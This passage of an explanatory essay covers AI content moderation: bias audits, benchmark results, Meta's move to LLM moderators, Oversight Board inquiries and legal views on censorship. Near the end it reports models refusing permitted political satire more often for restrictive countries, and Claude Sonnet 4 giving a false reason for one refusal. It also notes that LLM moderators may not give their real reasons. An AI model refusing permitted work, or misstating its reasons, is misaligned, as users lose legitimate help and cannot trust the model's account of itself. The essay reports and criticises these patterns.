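Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts improved the results of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Google's Gemma 2, but made two other general-purpose models worse. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. This lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A platform that made the same change would wrongly remove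 fewer posts but miss more abuse.

All eight systems in the audit are old or small by late-2026 standards, and none is the Gemini or Muse Spark model that Meta has used. The audit therefore doesn't show Meta's error rates by community, though it is a reason to ask Meta for them.

A newer comparison suggests that applying written rules is still difficult. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests two models that read rules in ordinary language but return only a choice, a probability or a score. One test uses 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments. Each pair comes from a single discussion and contains one comment that breaks a rule of that community and one that complies. For comparison, the paper also reports earlier results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which cleared only 68–69% of the compliant comments. In the illustration above, flagging 31% of innocent posts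 would mean removing about 30 million of them. Comments from a discussion that also contains a violation are probably harder to judge than ordinary posts, so the rate on a whole platform should be lower, but it would have to be far lower to avoid removing large numbers of innocent posts.

When Jev, the better of the two models, had only the rules, it cleared 61% of the compliant comments and named the right rule for 35% of the violating ones. When it instead received five similar past decisions and could choose only among the rules they involved, it cleared 90% of the compliant comments but named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violating ones. With both the full rules and the past decisions, it scored 63% and 44%, which is better than with the rules alone but still not very good.

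The study also tests whether a model's confidence can be used to choose which decisions to hand to a person. On posts from the social network Bluesky, Jev was right 87% of the time when given past decisions. It was at least 80% confident in 72% of its decisions, and it got 94% of those right. A platform could let software handle that group and send the rest to people, much as Meta says it wants to do. But the remaining 28% would be a lot of work for a team that has lost half its staff. On the Reddit comments, even Jev's confident answers were right only 68% of the time when it had the full rules and past decisions.

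### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently, responded within days of the March announcement. Its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the systems could bring significant benefits if they achieved Meta's goals. Users could face fewer wrongful removals and get better explanations, moderation in low-resource languages could improve, and reviewers would see less of the worst material.

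They also warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly and might not keep up with fast-moving crises, and that Meta would have to guard against biases and hallucinations (things a model makes up). More fundamentally, they objected to LLMs effectively deciding which speech stays up "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". They asked Meta to audit the systems' actual performance and publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. The 13% and 10% figures that Meta has since given reporters are averages, so they don't meet that request.

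On 1 October the Oversight Board announced research that will lead to guidance for all companies using LLMs to moderate content. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public how these systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person and how outsiders can audit the results. The Board had not yet published its report, which will draw partly on early, confidential access to Meta's LLM-based system. This access may let the Board find out what the employees and reporters could not, such as how often an LLM was responsible for a wrongful removal. Because the access is confidential, the Board may not be able to publish the data behind its conclusions.

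## Where moderation ends and censorship begins

Even if every wrongful removal by Meta were counted, people would still disagree about whether the removals were censorship, because they apply different standards. Some use the word only for what governments do. Human-rights lawyers look at what the speaker loses and whether the loss was justified. The legal scholar Tao Huang cares more about how a platform explains and reviews its decisions.

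### Who made the decision

If only a state can censor, a platform that deletes a lawful post is editing its own pages, even if it does so badly. US constitutional law comes close to this view. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate, and Texas forbade them to "censor" users' expression because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court treated Texas, rather than the platforms, as the threat to free speech. The majority reasoned that a platform filtering its main feed exercises editorial judgement, like a newspaper choosing articles or parade organisers turning a group away. The First Amendment protects that judgement even if the platform carries nearly everything users post, and a state may not override it to get a better balance of views.

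The ruling settles less than this suggests. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused on feeds like Facebook's and neglected whatever else the laws covered, possibly including direct messages. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC (2024)*, Justice Samuel Alito called most of the majority opinion "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that later courts need not follow.

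Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined platform owners who simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave an LLM to decide what is hateful. She questioned whether a human being would then have made the choice that the Constitution protects. Her doubt matters because, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out, she was one of only five justices who joined the majority in full. Barthold, in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, a podcast episode from the think tank TechFreedom, calls her opinion "wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects algorithms and AI.

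*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) interprets the ruling as protecting only the enforcement of a platform's own content guidelines. Policy-as-prompt moderation fits that description if staff write out the guidelines, because the model then applies choices that people made. If the instruction is a single word, the model makes nearly all the choices. Even detailed policies don't fully remove Barrett's doubt, because their wording only partly controls the model's verdicts.

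The best objection to reserving "censorship" for states is that it ignores private power. *Moody* concerns what Texas may do to Facebook, so it does little for a user who has lost their only large audience. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, quotes the claim that the largest platforms have more power over free expression than any court, king or president. That is exaggerated, because Facebook can't imprison anyone, but a company with billions of users can silence a person quite thoroughly without a government's help.

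### What the speaker loses

The human-rights test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. A state may restrict expression only through a law that is clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The restriction must serve an aim listed in the treaty, namely to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a state should not delete a post if a milder measure would work, or damage speech more than the aim justifies.

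In October 2025 the free-expression monitors of the UN and three regional bodies, covering Europe, the Americas and Africa, applied this test to AI in their *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They acknowledge that AI can help platforms find incitement, harassment and hate speech, but warn that AI moderation can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship. They also tell states that restrictions meant to control AI must not suppress legitimate political commentary or satire.

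Companies are not parties to the treaty. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, they have a responsibility to respect human rights, but it is not legally binding. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argues that automated moderation is often too opaque for anyone to show that a removal met the treaty's conditions. LLMs could make moderation more proportionate, for example by labeling a post that an older system would have deleted.

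The drafters of this test had states in mind, so it is hard to apply to platforms. A forum for grieving parents can reasonably ban political argument, while a government cannot. Wisniak accepts that platforms may set stricter rules than human-rights law would, as long as they respect necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. But whether a rule is necessary depends on whose purposes count. Almost any rule will pass if a company's own purposes count, but if only the treaty's aims count, the forum probably has to allow political argument.

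### Reasons and appeals

Most research on LLM moderators measures accuracy, usually by comparing their verdicts with human labels. Huang considers this misleading because people don't agree on the right label in hard cases. One example is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead". An American may take it as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur. A case can also be hard because the rule is vague, because two rules conflict or because applying a rule literally would defeat its purpose. Judges disagree on hard cases too, and US Supreme Court justices dissented in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases the court decided over about 20 years.

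For easy cases, Huang wants a system that decides accurately and quickly and that the public can inspect. In hard cases, a platform earns acceptance by giving good reasons and letting users contest its decisions, including through appeals. LLMs would then be most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, drafting explanations and finding context for human experts. Huang advised against using LLMs to replace ordinary reviewers, but Meta has since begun to do so.

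EFF takes a similar position in its 2026 post. In 2020 it argued that automated moderation should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. Because automated moderation proved permanent, EFF now asks under what conditions companies should use it, and says many of the safeguards it wanted are still missing. It concedes that AI can spare moderators the worst material and might become precise enough to reduce over-removal. Wisniak doubts the first benefit, arguing that platforms mainly want to cut costs and could treat moderators better, but concedes that LLMs might improve moderation in neglected languages and speed up appeals.

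The most serious problem with Huang's test is that LLMs may not give the real reasons for their decisions. Huang acknowledges that the explanations can be biased or invented, but expects users to be generally satisfied with them. A user who believes a false explanation will appeal on the wrong grounds. Wisniak also warns of a loop in which software reviews complaints about software, and would let LLMs sort appeals but not decide them. Moderation teams may already be going beyond that limit. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression*, participants in a discussion it held said that teams were using LLMs to help manage appeals and draft notices.

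The Florida and Texas laws would have required platforms to give reasons for removals. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day was too heavy a burden, while another thought platforms could expand their existing complaint process. The Supreme Court left the question open. LLMs weaken the argument about burden because they can write millions of explanations cheaply, but the laws would have achieved little if those explanations didn't give the real reasons for removal.

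### Pressure from governments

A government can influence what a platform removes without deciding on any particular post, for example by setting deadlines. The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives a platform one hour to take down a post after an official order, which favours companies with automated systems.

Fines can have a stronger effect if they punish only one kind of mistake. Suppose a platform pays €10,000 for each illegal post it leaves up and loses €1 in advertising for each lawful post it removes. Removal is then the cheaper choice whenever the chance that a post is illegal exceeds about 1 in 10,000. A company that set its classifier's threshold there could delete huge numbers of lawful posts without any official asking it to. Wisniak therefore urges lawmakers not to require or reward AI moderation without human oversight.

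Officials can also ask a platform to remove posts under the platform's own rules. The user then has no statute to challenge in court and may learn only that the post broke a community standard. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board says it asked Meta to publish how many government requests rely on Meta's rules and how many on national law. It also asked Meta to tell users when a removal follows a government request, which Meta began doing in 2024.

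These measures work best when a request concerns particular posts. If a ministry persuades a platform to add one sentence to a model's prompt, the change could affect every later post on that subject. The statistics might still record it as a single request or not at all. Wisniak describes a possible next step in which governments write regulations that platforms use directly as prompts. Citizens could at least read such a prompt if the government published it, but a platform could then blame the government for every bad removal.

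Governments also pay for research on moderation. In a February 2024 staff report, the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee accused the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, of funding AI tools for censorship at scale. The committee's most damaging evidence was the phrase "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship", from a pitch for a University of Michigan tool. The researchers described their work differently. The Michigan team presented its tool as a way to help platforms enforce their own misinformation policies more consistently, and a University of Wisconsin–Madison team said its tool would help journalists find and correct false claims. The foundation denied having any role in content policies.

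On either account, the platforms would have decided what to remove. Public funding alone doesn't make those decisions state censorship, but they would be if officials could use the grants to choose which opinions the tools flagged.

### A few models behind many platforms

Speech can also disappear from many platforms at once without anyone intending it. Few companies can afford to build the largest models, so most platforms adapt somebody else's. Wisniak calls the result an "algorithmic monoculture". If a developer's model wrongly classifies support for Palestinians as support for terrorism, every platform that uses the model makes the same error unless the platform corrects it.

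Posts about protest are especially prone to such mistakes. People organising against an oppressive government may write "destroy them" without planning to hurt anyone. Wisniak argues that models are trained on too few examples of such language because organisers often work in hiding and news coverage favours violent protests over peaceful ones. A shortage of dissenting speech made Yang's censorship classifier less accurate, and a similar shortage could lead a well-meaning platform to remove too much. Platforms could reduce the problem by training the model further on their own labelled posts.

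These arguments rest mostly on earlier research and interviews, and the Center did not measure how much of a model's bias remains after a platform adjusts the model. One result that Wisniak cites even points towards under-removal, since an LLM-based moderator correctly cleared 92.3% of permitted posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke the rules.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether widely used models treat criticism of some governments differently. It sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies, repeating each request five times. Two of the seven asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan,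 the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of the requests for critical material about the first group and 14% of those about the second.

This gap did not appear in the other requests. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused more than 90% of requests for material about violence. Some models showed no gap even for flyers and limericks. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places despite its permissive laws. The models may therefore have been avoiding subjects that are sensitive in China as well as criticism that is illegal somewhere, though the Board does not claim to know the cause.

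The study used only English prompts, sent from Australia, and bypassed the apps most people use. It covered just ten places, so the size of the gap is also uncertain. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, with a plausible range from 2.75 to 27.

A model's stated reason for refusing can also be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, stating that it made none against any political figure in any country, but it produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time.

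The study tested what models will write, so any effect on moderation is an inference. A model that avoids writing a flyer against the Thai king might also be quick to flag one as a violation. But given a written policy, it could fairly judge a flyer it would refuse to write. The Oversight Board used a small LLM with written criteria to decide which of the 13,524 responses were refusals, and the model agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample, though this was an easy task with narrow criteria. A better test of moderation would be to give models the same critical post about different governments, under the same policy, and compare how often they remove it.

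### A ministry's request

Suppose a platform bans misinformation that could cause serious harm. A defence ministry asks it to have its model remove "false claims about the army" under that rule, and the platform adds this instruction to the model's prompt. A woman then posts: "Soldiers fired on the crowd at the bridge. My brother is in hospital." Her post contradicts the ministry's announcement that nobody fired a shot.

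The model has no good way to tell who is right. As Wisniak explains, an LLM cannot check a claim against facts missing from the data it can access, and this model's training ended before that evening. If it can search the web, it may find only the ministry's announcement. In practice, "false" would mean "contradicts the ministry", and the filter would come close to sorting posts by subject, as the leaked Chinese prompt did.

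If only states can censor, the answer depends on what the ministry said to the platform, which the woman cannot find out. The removal would be state censorship if the ministry threatened to block the platform, but not if it made a polite request, because the company would have applied its own rule and could have declined. US law, for example, lets officials persuade a company but not coerce it.

The case against removal is clearer under the human-rights test. National security is a permitted aim, but the ministry's request is not a law, and the misinformation rule did not mention the army. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, has said that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. Removal also seems unnecessary because the platform could show the ministry's denial beside the post. The platform should look for a way to respect the woman's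 rights despite the ministry's demand.

This is a hard case by Huang's criteria because the facts are disputed and the rule is vague. The platform should send the woman a notice that mentions the ministry's request, and a person should look at whatever evidence she has. But the platform could do all this and still keep the post down because its reviewer trusts the ministry. These steps give her a chance to correct the mistake, but they don't make the ministry's request more acceptable.

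The human-rights test works best here because it covers both the request and the platform's handling of the post. It would not protect every false claim about the army. If a forged evacuation order was sending people towards a minefield, and the ministry proved the forgery and relied on a clear law, the platform could justifiably have its model remove every copy that users passed off as real.
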